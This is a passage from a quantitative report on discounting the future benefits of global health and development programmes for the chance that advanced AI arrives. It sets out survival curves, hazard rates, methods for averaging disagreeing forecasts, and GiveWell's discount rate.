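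Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South use AI, and that the gap is still widening. The news site iAfrica gives Microsoft's figures for individual countries, including 10.1% for Nigeria, 8.7% for Kenya and under 8% for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. These shares are approximate because Microsoft infers them from activity on its own products and adjusts for market share and internet access.

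A new seed or vaccine can't be delivered over existing phones and cables the way a chatbot can. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. But regulators can shorten later stages. Modified cotton reached 80% of South Africa's cotton land in five years, partly because of streamlined approval, compared with about ten years in the United States.

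### Whether the old delays apply to AI

Two optimistic accounts of how quickly AI could reach poor countries are not yet much evidence about the lag, because one is a conditional promise and the other is a plan. The World Bank says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* describes Horizon1000, which plans to work in 1,000 primary health care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Even after AI arrives, an AI assistant in a clinic would make the nurse more useful long before it made the clinic unnecessary.

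A more serious objection is that people had to spread every earlier technology themselves. An AI that could design factories, train staff and manage supply chains might remove many of the obstacles that slowed electricity. Rethink Priorities does not focus on superintelligence, so its analysis does not resolve this objection. The historical delays are also measured from invention, when many technologies were barely usable, whereas the systems in AI forecasts would be capable from the start. The solar cell, for example, was invented in 1954 and took an average of 56 years to spread, largely because early cells were so expensive.

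Still, somebody would have to build the power lines, and a hostile government could block even a very capable AI. The lag should therefore depend partly on the forecast. The test-passing system behind the short forecast might well spread like other software, while physical changes follow slowly. The more capable system behind the long forecast could do much more to speed up its own spread. A user who keeps the same lag for both forecasts is probably making it too short for the test-passing system or too long for the more capable one.

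### Questions for setting q and the lag

A user can set both inputs for most interventions by answering five questions.

1. **What has to keep working for the benefit to continue?** If the answer is an employer, a law or a company's promise, q should be high. If people already carry the benefit in their bodies, q should be much lower.
2. **Where is it?** A job that depends on foreign buyers can disappear before AI has spread locally, so the lag should be short.
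3. **What would replace it?** Software that runs on existing phones suggests a lag of around five years, close to the internet's average. A physical product suggests fifteen or more, and longer still in the poorest places.
4. **Who would pay for the replacement to reach these people?** If there is no obvious buyer and the government is unwilling, q should come down.
5. **Would AI make the benefit more useful?** If so, the user should raise the benefits entered for later years and leave q alone.

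The table shows results for the thirty-year programme under some possible answers, using illustrative values of q and L. Each pair gives the result for the short forecast first, then the long one.

| Answer | q | L | Chance the benefit still flows in year 20 | Units kept out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on jobs that AI replaces at once | 100% | 0 | 10%; 65% | 7.9; 21.9 |
| Software replaces it over existing phones | 100% | 5 | 18%; 73% | 12.7; 24.2 |
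| A physical product replaces it | 100% | 15 | 56%; 90% | 21.7; 27.7 |
| The same product has an even chance of reaching these people | 50% | 15 | 78%; 95% | 25.9; 28.9 |
| Only a catastrophe could end it | 10% | 0 | 91%; 97% | 27.8; 29.2 |

A longer lag shifts the survival curve to the right, which fully protects the early years and partly protects the later ones. A lower q makes the curve fall more slowly and level off higher, so it matters most for benefits that arrive late. With q at 100%, a fifteen-year lag raises the short forecast's result to 21.7 units, almost the same as the long forecast's result with no lag. If the replacement took as long to spread as electricity did, it would arrive after the programme had ended, and the discount would be zero under either forecast.

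## Turning a forecast into a year-by-year survival curve

The survival curve requires F(t), the chance of arrival by year t, for every year in which a programme produces benefits. Forecasters usually give only a few dates, so the user has to estimate F(t) for the years between them and after the last one. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Write each date as a number of years from now, next to the chance of arrival by then. If the forecast assumes that AI arrives at some point, multiply each chance by the probability of that assumption.
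2. Fit a cumulative distribution, F(t), that passes through or close to those points.
3. Subtract it from one to get the survival curve: S(t) = 1 − F(t).
4. Find each year's hazard by dividing the chance of arrival in that year by the chance of no arrival before it: h(t) = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) ÷ (1 − F(t − 1)).

The division in the last step is easy to forget. Suppose F is 31.8% after 19 years and 33.6% after 20. Seen from today, the chance that AI arrives in year 20 is 1.8%. The hazard for that year is 1.8% ÷ 68.2%, or 2.6%, because it assumes that AI has not arrived in the first 19 years, and the chance of that is 68.2%.

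### The constant-hazard shortcut

If the hazard is the same every year, a single point on the forecast fixes the whole curve. For a chance p of arrival within n years:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If a forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within n years, the annual hazard is 1 − 2^(−1/n). For the short forecast, n is 6 and the hazard is 10.9% a year. Dividing 50% by six gives 8.3%, which is too low. Each year's hazard applies only to the cases in which AI has not yet arrived, so 8.3% a year gives only a 41% chance of arrival within six years.

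The long forecast's 40% chance within 24 years gives 1 − 0.6^(1/24), or 2.1% a year, which also fits the panel's figure for 2100.

A constant hazard gives the survival curve a half-life, which is 6 years for the short forecast and about 33 years for the long one. The continuous formula e^(−rt) needs a rate slightly higher than the annual hazard to produce the same curve. For the short forecast, r is ln 2 ÷ 6, or 11.6%. Entering 11.6% as an annual hazard would make the discount slightly too heavy.

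### What the shortcut hides

The panel gave enough dates to check whether the hazard in its forecast is constant. The Forecasting Research Institute's corrected figures are 20% by year 13, 40% by year 24, 60% by year 39 and 80% by year 74. The simplest fit assumes a constant hazard between consecutive points, which gives 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% until 2100.

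A hazard that rises and then falls makes sense for AI. It could rise as research and computing power accumulate, then fall if AI still hasn't arrived after several decades, because that would suggest the problem is harder than people thought.

Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, sort the common distributions by the hazards they allow. The exponential has a constant hazard, while the hazards of the Weibull, gamma and Gompertz can only rise or only fall. The log-logistic, log-normal and generalised gamma can rise and then fall. The log-logistic is the easiest of these to use in a spreadsheet:

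F(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (m/t)^k)

Here m is the median number of years until arrival, and k sets how tightly the possible dates cluster around the median. The hazard rises and then falls whenever k is above one. A user can calculate k as ln 9 ÷ ln(upper quartile ÷ lower quartile), where the quartiles are the numbers of years from now within which the forecast gives arrival a 75% and a 25% chance.

For the long forecast, a curve with a median of 30.6 years and a k of 1.6 matches all four of the panel's figures to within half a percentage point. The hazard peaks in the late 2040s.

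The short forecast gives only a median, so the user has to take its shape from another forecast. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036 for the first general AI system, which were 1.4 and 10 years away. Those quartiles give a k of about 1.125. With that k and a median of six years, the hazard peaks at 12% in the second year, then falls to 7% by year ten and 4% by year twenty.

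The table compares the chance of no arrival under the two shapes.

| Years from now | Short, constant hazard | Short, log-logistic | Long, constant hazard | Long, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 31% | 36% | 81% | 86% |
| 20 | 10% | 21% | 65% | 66% |
| 40 | 1% | 11% | 43% | 39% |

For the short forecast, the choice of curve shape makes almost no difference in the first decade. A programme that does one unit of good a year for ten years keeps 5.6 of its 10 units with either shape. If it runs for thirty years, it keeps 7.9 of 30 units with a constant hazard and 9.9 with the log-logistic. A programme whose 10 units all arrive in years 21 to 30 keeps 0.6 with a constant hazard and 1.7 with the log-logistic, almost three times as much.

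Anyone using the short forecast can therefore keep the shortcut for pain relief or a single season of malaria treatment. But it discounts too heavily for schooling that raises adult earnings, slow-growing trees or research that takes twenty years to reach use. The shape of the curve matters much less for the long forecast. The thirty-year programme keeps 21.9 units with a constant hazard and 22.6 with the log-logistic.

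The later part of the curve remains uncertain even when the early part fits well. Sweeting and colleagues fitted seven distributions to the survival of patients with low- and medium-grade breast cancer, followed for at most 7.3 years, then extended each curve to thirty years. The average time a patient would live within those thirty years ranged from 7.5 to 14.3 years, depending on the distribution. This average is the area under the survival curve, so it corresponds to the units that a thirty-year programme keeps.

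Adding national death rates and allowing for some patients being cured narrowed the range to between 13.5 and 17.5 years. There is no life table for AI, but a forecast that includes probabilities for distant dates can help in a similar way. The panel's figure for 2100 limits how much its curve can vary, although that figure is an opinion rather than an observation.

### The chance that AI never arrives

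Some forecasts leave a chance that AI does not arrive at all. If π is that chance, and S_u(t) is the survival curve in the cases where AI does eventually arrive, the full curve is:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

The curve then levels off at π rather than zero. In the panel's forecast, π is 20% if the user treats "not before 2100" as "never". In 2050, S_u is 50%, so S is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%.

A user who ignores the 20% and treats 2050 as an ordinary median gets a hazard of 2.8% a year instead of 2.1%. The thirty-year programme then keeps 19.8 units instead of 21.9.

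The error can be larger in a model that stops at a fixed year. The yearly chances of arrival up to that year add up to less than 100%, and a modeller may divide each one by their total to make them add up to 100%, which makes arrival certain by the final year. Under the long forecast, the chance of arrival within 40 years is 57%. If a 40-year model rescales that to 100%, the chance of arrival within 24 years rises from 40% to 70%, and the thirty-year programme keeps only 15.9 units. The modeller should keep the original chances and record the remaining 43% as "no arrival within the period".

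How high to set the floor is a harder question, because a curve that seems to flatten may still be falling slowly. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 people who would all eventually experience the event being studied. When observation stopped early, standard tests gave clear evidence that some people never would, and the fitted model estimated their share at 54–56%. With longer observation, the estimate fell to about 25%, still far above the true share of zero.

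The panel's forecast has the same ambiguity. The log-logistic curve fits the panel's figures without a floor, but a 20% floor also fits the figure for 2100. The two curves separate only after 2100. By 2200, the chance of no arrival is about 6% on the log-logistic curve and 20% with the floor. A funder whose programme ends before 2100 does not need to choose between them.

The floor is much lower for Metaculus, the source of the short forecast. In February 2025, its forecasters gave a 1.7% chance of arrival after 2199. The log-logistic version of the short forecast gives 2.2%, while the constant hazard gives about two in a billion. The constant hazard is clearly wrong about the very distant future, but this matters only for benefits that could last for centuries.

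Putter and Andersen also object to the idea of "never" itself, because patients who never relapse often die of something else. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, older patients were more likely to die before they could relapse, but a model with a "cured" group suggested that they were somewhat more likely to be cured of relapse.

Similarly, AI may never arrive because a nuclear war destroys the industry that would have built it. The programme's benefits would probably not survive that war either. The floor should therefore include only cases in which AI never arrives and the world otherwise carries on. The panel's 20% does not separate these cases from the others, so using all of it as the floor slightly overstates the programme's lasting benefits.

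### Adding other causes

Wars, pandemics and political upheaval can also end a benefit. If these causes are independent of AI, the user multiplies the survival probabilities:

Overall survival = S(other causes) × (1 − q × F(t − L))

The second factor is the AI curve from the previous section, where q is the chance that AI's arrival ends the benefit and L is the lag. Sweeting and colleagues also multiply survival probabilities to combine deaths from cancer with deaths from other causes. In continuous time, this is the same as adding the hazards, but adding annual hazards slightly overstates the total.

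Tarsney's example of such a hazard is Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will not survive the next century, which Tarsney converts to about 0.69% a year. It is the most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk he knows of. Combined with the short forecast's 10.9%, it gives 11.5%, which barely changes the result. It matters more under the long forecast, where the thirty-year programme's retained benefit falls from 21.9 units to 20.0.

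Including other hazards also keeps the floor from producing infinite values. If there is a 2% chance that AI never arrives and no other hazard, a programme that does one unit of good a year forever has infinite expected value. Adding Rees's hazard makes the total finite, at 10.4 units under the short forecast with the floor and 7.7 without it. The floor therefore raises the value of a permanent benefit by about a third, even though few people would think about a 2% chance.

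The main danger in combining causes is counting AI twice. Rees's estimate covers human extinction from any cause, so any part of it that reflects AI is already in the AI curve. GiveWell's 4% discount rate raises the same problem because it includes 1.4 percentage points for changes that could upend the world. If that whole allowance were for AI, leaving it in would reduce the thirty-year programme's benefit from 21.9 units to 18.2 under the long forecast, and from 7.9 to 7.1 under the short one. The reduction is larger under the long forecast because the AI hazard is lower.

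The safest approach is to list the causes and assign each to only one factor. AI catastrophes belong in q, while wars and pandemics unrelated to AI belong in the survival curve for other causes. If nobody knows how much of an existing allowance reflects AI, the user can run the calculation with and without the whole allowance and report both results.

Multiplication is only approximate when the causes affect each other. For instance, a war over Taiwan could destroy chip factories and delay AI, so the years with the highest risk of war might have a lower risk from AI. For most programmes, this error is probably smaller than the uncertainty about q.

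### After a year without arrival

If a year passes and AI has not arrived, the user drops that year from the curve and rescales the rest:

New S(t) = old S(t + 1) ÷ old S(1)

With a constant hazard, each year that passes without arrival leaves the short forecast's chance of arrival within the next six years at 50%, so its median date moves one year later.

With other shapes, the result depends on whether the hazard is rising or falling. In the log-logistic version of the short forecast, the median is 6 years away now, but it would be 6.4 years away after one year without arrival and 9.2 after five. In the log-logistic version of the long forecast, the chance of arrival within the next ten years is 14% now, but it would be 23% after ten years without arrival.

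This rule uses only the fact that AI has not arrived, and other news can easily outweigh that fact. In late October 2025, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was June 2033. Applying the rule to a log-logistic curve with that forecast's median and quartiles would have moved the median to about September 2034 after a year. Instead, Metaculus's median had moved to November 2030 by 26 October 2026. The system had not arrived, but forecasters had seen another year of AI progress, and some of them may have been new to the question.

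Replacing an old forecast with a new one is therefore better than continuing to adjust the old one by formula. A new forecast already takes the uneventful year into account, so applying the rule to it as well would count that year twice. Some forecasters explicitly condition their estimates on AGI not having arrived yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports an older estimate of this kind, by the researcher Davidson, of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who reuses such a figure years later has to update it first.

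This report keeps the short forecast's median at six years so that the worked examples remain comparable. A funder who prefers Metaculus's latest date, about four years away, would use an annual rate of 1 − 2^(−1/4), or 15.9%. The ten-year programme then keeps 4.4 units instead of 5.6.

### Survival probabilities for the two reference forecasts

The table below uses the constant hazards to give the chance that AI has not arrived by the end of each year. The last two columns add up those chances from year one, which gives the expected total benefit of a programme that does one unit of good a year until AI arrives and none afterwards.

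If arrival might not end the benefit, or might end it only after a delay, the user applies the formula from the previous section, where F(t − L) is 100% minus the survival probability in the row for year t − L.

For benefits more than about fifteen years away, anyone using the short forecast should also try the log-logistic curve.

| Year | Short forecast: no arrival yet | Long forecast: no arrival yet | Short forecast: units kept so far | Long forecast: units kept so far |
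|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 79% | 96% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 71% | 94% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 56% | 90% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 31% | 81% | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 15 | 18% | 73% | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 10% | 65% | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| 25 | 6% | 59% | 7.7 | 19.2 |
| 30 | 3% | 53% | 7.9 | 21.9 |
| 40 | 1% | 43% | 8.1 | 26.6 |
| 50 | 0.3% | 34% | 8.1 | 30.4 |

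## Combining forecasts that disagree

A funder who thinks either reference forecast could be right needs one discount that reflects both. To get it, the funder calculates the programme's value under each forecast and averages the values, weighting each by the chance that its forecast is right. Averaging the arrival dates or the hazard rates instead gives a different answer, and the difference is large for slow programmes.

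### A worked comparison

Take a programme that does nothing for seven years, then one unit of good a year for 40 years, from year 8 to year 47. (The timing comes from GiveWell's model of how deworming raises children's later earnings.) Discount each year's unit by 4% a year for reasons other than AI, and assume that AI's arrival ends the benefit at once. For a constant hazard h, the value is:

Value = sum from t = 8 to t = 47 of ((1 − h) ÷ 1.04)^t

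With no AI hazard, the programme is worth 15.0 discounted units. Under the short forecast it is worth 2.0 units, and under the long forecast 9.6, so the retained shares are 0.13 and 0.64. If the two forecasts are equally likely to be right, the expected retained share is the average, about 0.39.

Averaging the two survival curves first gives the same result. Write w for the weight on the long forecast, and let b(t) include the 4% discount. Then:

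w × Σ b(t)S_long(t) + (1 − w) × Σ b(t)S_short(t) = Σ b(t) × [w × S_long(t) + (1 − w) × S_short(t)]

The bracketed term on the right is the averaged curve. In year 20, for example, the chance that AI has not arrived is 65% on the long forecast and 10% on the short one, so weighting them equally gives 38%.

The other methods all distort that curve.

| Method | Retained share |
|---|---|
| Average the values, or the survival curves | 0.39 |
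| Average the hazard rates (6.5% a year) | 0.28 |
| Average the median dates (about 19 years away) | 0.48 |
| Count nothing after the short forecast's median of six years | 0 |

A constant hazard of 6.5% leaves only a 26% chance that AI has not arrived by year 20. By year 40 the chance is 7%, compared with 22% under the averaged curve. Averaging the medians errs in the opposite direction, because it largely ignores the substantial chance that AI arrives before the programme has produced anything. The cut-off fails completely because it excludes every benefit, the first of which comes two years after the deadline.

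In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a political example of the cut-off mistake. He reads Kokotajlo's forecast as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

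### Why averaging the hazards fails

Lowering the hazard by 4.4 percentage points from its average of 6.5% raises the programme's retained share by 0.36, from 0.28 to 0.64. Raising the hazard by 4.4 points lowers the share by only 0.14. These two possible errors are equally likely, but they don't cancel because the first changes the retained share far more.

A function with this shape is *convex*, which means that a straight line joining any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least as high as its value at the average input. The chance of surviving t years, (1 − h)^t, is convex in h whenever t is two or more, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. The value of any benefit stream that lasts beyond the first year is therefore a convex function of the hazard, so averaging hazards always undervalues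 it.

Averaging the hazards undervalues a stream of benefits more when the benefits come later. Over a single year, it gives the same result as averaging the values, because (1 − h) is linear in h. For the earlier programme that does one unit of good a year for ten years, without the 4% discount, averaging the values gives 7.3 units and averaging the hazards gives 7.0. For the stream that starts in year 8, averaging the hazards understates the correct value by more than a quarter.

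Ordinary discount rates have the same problem. GiveWell uses a single rate of 4%. Suppose an analyst thinks 2% and 6% are equally likely to be right. The stream is worth 23.8 units at 2% and 10.0 at 6%. The average, 16.9, is 12% more than the 15.0 units it is worth at 4%. The value of a programme whose benefits come within a year or two would barely change. Using the best single guess for the rate therefore undervalues slow programmes relative to fast ones, even if the guess is right on average.

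Forecast users can safely average some inputs. One is q, the chance that arrival ends the benefit, because the survival curve is linear in q. Someone who thinks a q of 40% and a q of 80% are equally likely can enter 60%, provided that their uncertainty about q is independent of the arrival date.

### How the effective rate falls over time

Economists faced this problem in the 1990s, when they had to decide how much climate damage centuries from now should count today. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) supposed that any of several interest rates might turn out to be correct, each with a known probability. He argued that we should average the discount factors, meaning what a future dollar is worth today under each rate, and that the rate implied by this average falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

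His proof treats the effective rate at each date as a weighted average of the possible rates. Each rate's weight is its probability multiplied by the discount factor it implies. The discount factor shrinks faster under a high rate than under a low one, so the high rate's weight approaches zero over time. If each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls each year by the variance of the possible rates, calculated with the current weights, so it falls faster when disagreement is wider.

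*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) illustrates this with two pairs of discount rates, each averaging 4%. If the rate is equally likely to be 3% or 5%, the single rate that gives the right value over 100 years is 3.6%. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the single rate is 1.7%.

With equal weights on the two AI forecasts, the effective hazard falls from 6.5% in the first year to 5.1% in year 8, 3.4% in year 20 and 2.3% in year 40. Each forecast has a constant hazard, but the combined hazard falls because each year without AI's arrival is evidence for the long forecast. The weight on that forecast should rise from 50% to 66% after seven years without arrival, and to 86% after 19.

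*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied the idea to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Weitzman found that even if they all believed in a constant rate, this spread of opinion would make the effective rate decline significantly over time. Freeman and Groom fitted a smooth distribution to the positive answers and calculated a combined rate of 4.0% for a benefit one year away, 3.3% for 30 years, 2.4% for 100 years and 1.3% for 400 years.

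The closest match to the AI problem is a biology paper, *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou 1998). It considers a reward that might never be delivered, as when another animal raids a food store. If the hazard rate is known and constant, a risk-neutral recipient should discount exponentially, by the same proportion for each year of delay. But people in experiments behave as if the hazard falls with delay, and uncertainty about the hazard can explain this.

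*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's mathematics. The recipient weights each possible hazard by its probability of being the true one. If λ is the hazard in continuous time and f(λ) its probability density, the average chance of receiving a reward after t years is:

∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

When f is an exponential distribution with mean k, this equals exactly 1 ÷ (1 + kt), a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls quickly at first and slowly later. The two reference forecasts have an average continuous-time hazard of 6.8% a year. With that as the mean, the hyperbolic curve gives a 42% chance of no arrival by year 20 and a 27% chance by year 40. If the hazard were known to be 6.8%, the chances would be 25% and 6%.

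Economists have disputed Weitzman's rule for interest rates. An alternative is to compound a project's costs and benefits forward to a future date and average those values, which favours a higher rate when interest rates are uncertain. Freeman (2010) proved that this alternative can lead a planner to reject projects that would make people better off, and sided with Weitzman. The dispute has no real counterpart for AI arrival, because a survival probability is a chance rather than a price. Anyone unsure which of two forecasts is right can find the overall chance by averaging the two.

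### Most of the remaining value comes from late arrival

If the short and long forecasts are given equal weight, there is a 38% chance that AI has not arrived by year 20, and those cases account for 85% of the programme's expected value. The long forecast accounts for 83% of the expected value. If the short forecast instead predicted that AI would arrive tomorrow, the long forecast would account for all of it, and the retained share would still be 0.32.

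So the weight on the long forecast usually matters more than the exact date of the short one. The table shows the programme's retained share for different weights, with the short forecast's median at four, six or eight years. In late October 2026, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was about four years away.

| Weight on the long forecast | Short median 4 years | Short median 6 years | Short median 8 years |
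|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Raising the weight from 10% to 90% more than triples the result in the middle column. At equal weights, making the short median two years earlier lowers the result by no more than shifting seven percentage points of weight to the short forecast does. A funder running a slow programme could therefore ignore most news that moves the short median by a few months, unless the news also makes a late arrival less plausible.

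The exception is a funder who is nearly certain of the short forecast. At a 10% weight on the long forecast, moving the short median from four years to eight doubles the share of the programme's benefits that remains after discounting. The shape of the short curve also matters more here, because benefits that arrive slowly depend on its tail. Replacing the constant hazard with the log-logistic curve fitted earlier raises the remaining share from 0.13 to 0.22 under the short forecast alone, and from 0.39 to 0.43 when the two forecasts are weighted equally.

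Ord's argument for broad forecasts also counts against near-certainty. Well-informed people still disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to believe that equally capable people who think otherwise are very unlikely to be right. Forecasters are often less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, but Ord reports that his forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks has a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. The constant-hazard version of the short forecast puts that chance at only 6%, even though its median is later.

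An equal mixture of the two reference forecasts is close to Ord's view. The mixture has a median of 2039, and its middle 80% runs from under 2 to about 76 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. This similarity suggests that equal weights are not an unusual starting point, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

Weitzman also concluded that planners of long-lived projects should lean towards the design that would be best if the discount rate turned out to be low, because low-rate scenarios count for most in valuing the distant future. For a slow programme facing AI, this means designing for late AI. For instance, a training scheme that pays off in the 2040s should suit the ordinary economy its graduates would find if AI came late, since in most other cases the scheme would achieve little under any design.

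### Forecasters who share evidence

Freeman and Groom raise a serious difficulty for this way of using opinion surveys. Weitzman's economists may have been giving ethical views about how to treat future generations, or they may have been forecasting an interest rate that will one day be known. Ethical differences remain however many people answer. Forecasting errors tend to cancel, so if the forecasters are unbiased and independent, each additional one narrows the uncertainty. With n such forecasters whose errors have variance σ², the effective rate over H years is:

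Mean forecast − ½ × σ² × H ÷ n

When n is large, the second term is close to zero and the rate hardly falls. Freeman and Groom tested the case where the 2,160 economists' views overlapped so much that they were equivalent to only 12 independent ones. Even then, the 400-year rate was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

The objection applies to AI forecasts because they concern a fact that will one day be known. If a great many independent forecasters made unbiased errors around one true hazard, and their average was 6.5%, a funder could be fairly confident in 6.5%. The retained share would then be close to 0.28, and averaging the shares implied by the individual forecasts would overstate it.

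Two forecasts are far too few for that. If they were independent estimates of one true hazard, the standard error of their average would be half the gap between them, or 4.4 percentage points. Giving each forecast a 50% chance of being exactly right produces the same spread, so the answer is still near 0.39.

AI forecasters are also not independent. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspects that few people who state a date have worked it out themselves, and that most of the effective altruism community's beliefs about AI timelines may come from something like the same ten people. Listeners who treat every stated date as independent evidence become too confident. A commenter on the post adds that technical arguments can hide this deference, because someone may repeat the reasons for a date while mostly trusting the person who gave them.

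The remedy is to count sources of evidence instead of people. Suppose eight advisers give a funder an early date and two give a late one. Weighting the advisers equally puts 20% on the long forecast, and the programme keeps 0.23 of its value. If the eight got their view from two people, while the other two advisers worked independently, the two forecasts get equal weight and the programme keeps 0.39. Clarke advises asking anyone who offers a date how they arrived at it, and a funder needs those answers to make this correction.

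### When the programme's worth depends on the date

Averaging values with simple weights assumes that a year of benefit is worth the same whichever forecast is right. Weitzman made the equivalent assumption about investments and noted that dropping it complicates the mathematics but doesn't change the basic point.

The assumption may be wrong for a programme that raises incomes. If AI comes late, the beneficiaries' country may have decades of ordinary growth first, and each extra dollar would then help them less. But if AI comes late because of a long global depression, each extra dollar would help them more. The user can allow for this by adjusting the yearly benefit under each forecast before averaging. If a unit is worth 30% less when the long forecast is right, the expected value falls from 0.39 of the original total to 0.29. If it is worth 30% more, the expected value rises to 0.48.

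Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* takes a similar approach to deciding when to spend money on making AI go well. Forethought says a funder should consider both the probability of each arrival scenario and the impact a strategy would have in it, but estimates only how the impact differs between scenarios. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it happens by 2045. Those figures do not apply to a health programme, but they show that value need not rise or fall steadily with the arrival date. A user who suspects a similar pattern needs at least three scenarios, because two would miss the peak in the middle.

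If q and the lag also differ between the forecasts, the user should calculate the value under each forecast in full, using that forecast's own q and lag. Averaging the lags first would discard the connection between the lag and the arrival date.

### When the forecasts are about different events

Mixing forecasts is simplest when every forecaster has answered the same question. Ord suggests mixing the 2023 forecasts of three researchers, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, but their ranges overlapped substantially.

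The two reference forecasts are about different events. The short forecast is for a system that passes certain tests, and the long one is for a more capable system that could easily come decades later. Someone could therefore accept both forecasts in full, and giving each a 50% weight would wrongly represent that person as unsure about the dates. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists this confusion, in which people use the same words to forecast very different things, among common errors.

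Before setting weights, the user should therefore convert both forecasts into dates for the end of the programme's benefit. Suppose the benefit would end ten years after the test-passing system arrives, but immediately after the more capable one does. The short forecast then gives a retained share of 0.41 instead of 0.13, while the long one stays at 0.64. This removes more than half of the apparent disagreement. Only the rest is about timing, and weighting the two forecasts equally gives a retained share of 0.52.

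The ten-year figure is an illustration, and someone else might defend two years or twenty. The disagreement would then be about how fast AI spreads, which both sides can investigate, rather than about forecast dates for systems they define differently.

### What to report

Because the retained share depends on the weight given to each forecast, the user should report both its value at the preferred weight and its range across plausible weights. For this programme, the retained share is 0.39 at equal weights and rises from 0.18 to 0.59 as the weight on the long forecast goes from 10% to 90%.

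The user should also report the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose that, with AI ignored, the slow programme does m times as much good per dollar as the best alternative, whose benefits all arrive at once and so lose nothing to AI. The slow programme is the better choice when its retained share is above 1 ÷ m. The weight on the long forecast at which the two are equal is:

w = (1/m − 0.134) ÷ 0.502

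The funder needs to put a weight of at least 73% on the long forecast to prefer the slow programme if m is two, 40% if m is three, and 13% if m is five. Whatever the weight, the slow programme is better if m is above about 7.5 and worse if m is below about 1.6. Two trustees who put 50% and 80% on the long forecast would both prefer the slow programme if m is three, so they don't need to agree on dates. If m is two, only the second would prefer it, so their disagreement about dates still matters.

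Finally, the user should vary one input at a time and list the results by size of effect. The table shows this for the same programme, starting from equal weights, a q of 100% and no lag.

| Input changed | Values tried | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that arrival ends the benefit (q) | 100% to 50% | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Weight on the long forecast | 25% to 75% | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Lag, under both forecasts | 0 to 10 years | 0.39 to 0.60 |
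| Median of the short forecast | 4 to 8 years | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Discount for other reasons | 2% to 6% a year | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Shape of the short forecast | Constant hazard to log-logistic | 0.39 to 0.43 |

The order depends partly on the ranges, so the user should publish those too. If an analyst is already sure that q lies between 90% and 100%, q would rank near the bottom. For most slow programmes, though, q and the lag are both uncertain and influential, so an analyst would probably learn more by studying what AI would do to the programme's beneficiaries than by refining the date in the short forecast.

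## Applying the discount to global health programmes

A mosquito net can save a child's life. It can also spare her repeated bouts of malaria, which may help her earn more as an adult. AI's arrival would affect these benefits differently, because the extra earnings depend on her having paid work in 2045, while a death prevented in 2027 stays prevented whatever happens to the economy. A user should therefore split a health programme's benefits into income gains and lives saved, discount each separately and add the results.

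### What GiveWell's 4% contains

GiveWell already makes this split in its published analyses, and its 4% discount rate applies to the income side. In an internal note that it describes as rough, GiveWell (2020) builds the rate from three parts:

- **1.7% for rising consumption.** People will probably be richer later, so a given gain will matter less to them.
- **1.4% for temporal uncertainty.** This is the yearly chance that an unforeseen event or long-term change stops the benefit. The note's examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability.
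- **0.9% for compounding non-monetary benefits.** Money that arrives earlier can reduce stress and improve nutrition, and those improvements lead to others.

The note does not discount benefits for impatience. James Snowden, its main researcher, recommended a 4% discount rate. Caitlin McGugan, who gave an independent view, preferred 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

Much of this is judgement. For example, the 0.9% was once 1.9%. Snowden wanted to cut it to zero after evidence that the effects of cash grants fade, but McGugan objected, and they halved it.

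The 1.7% comes from a formula, which matters later because AI could change one of its inputs:

Rate for rising consumption = (η − 1) × g

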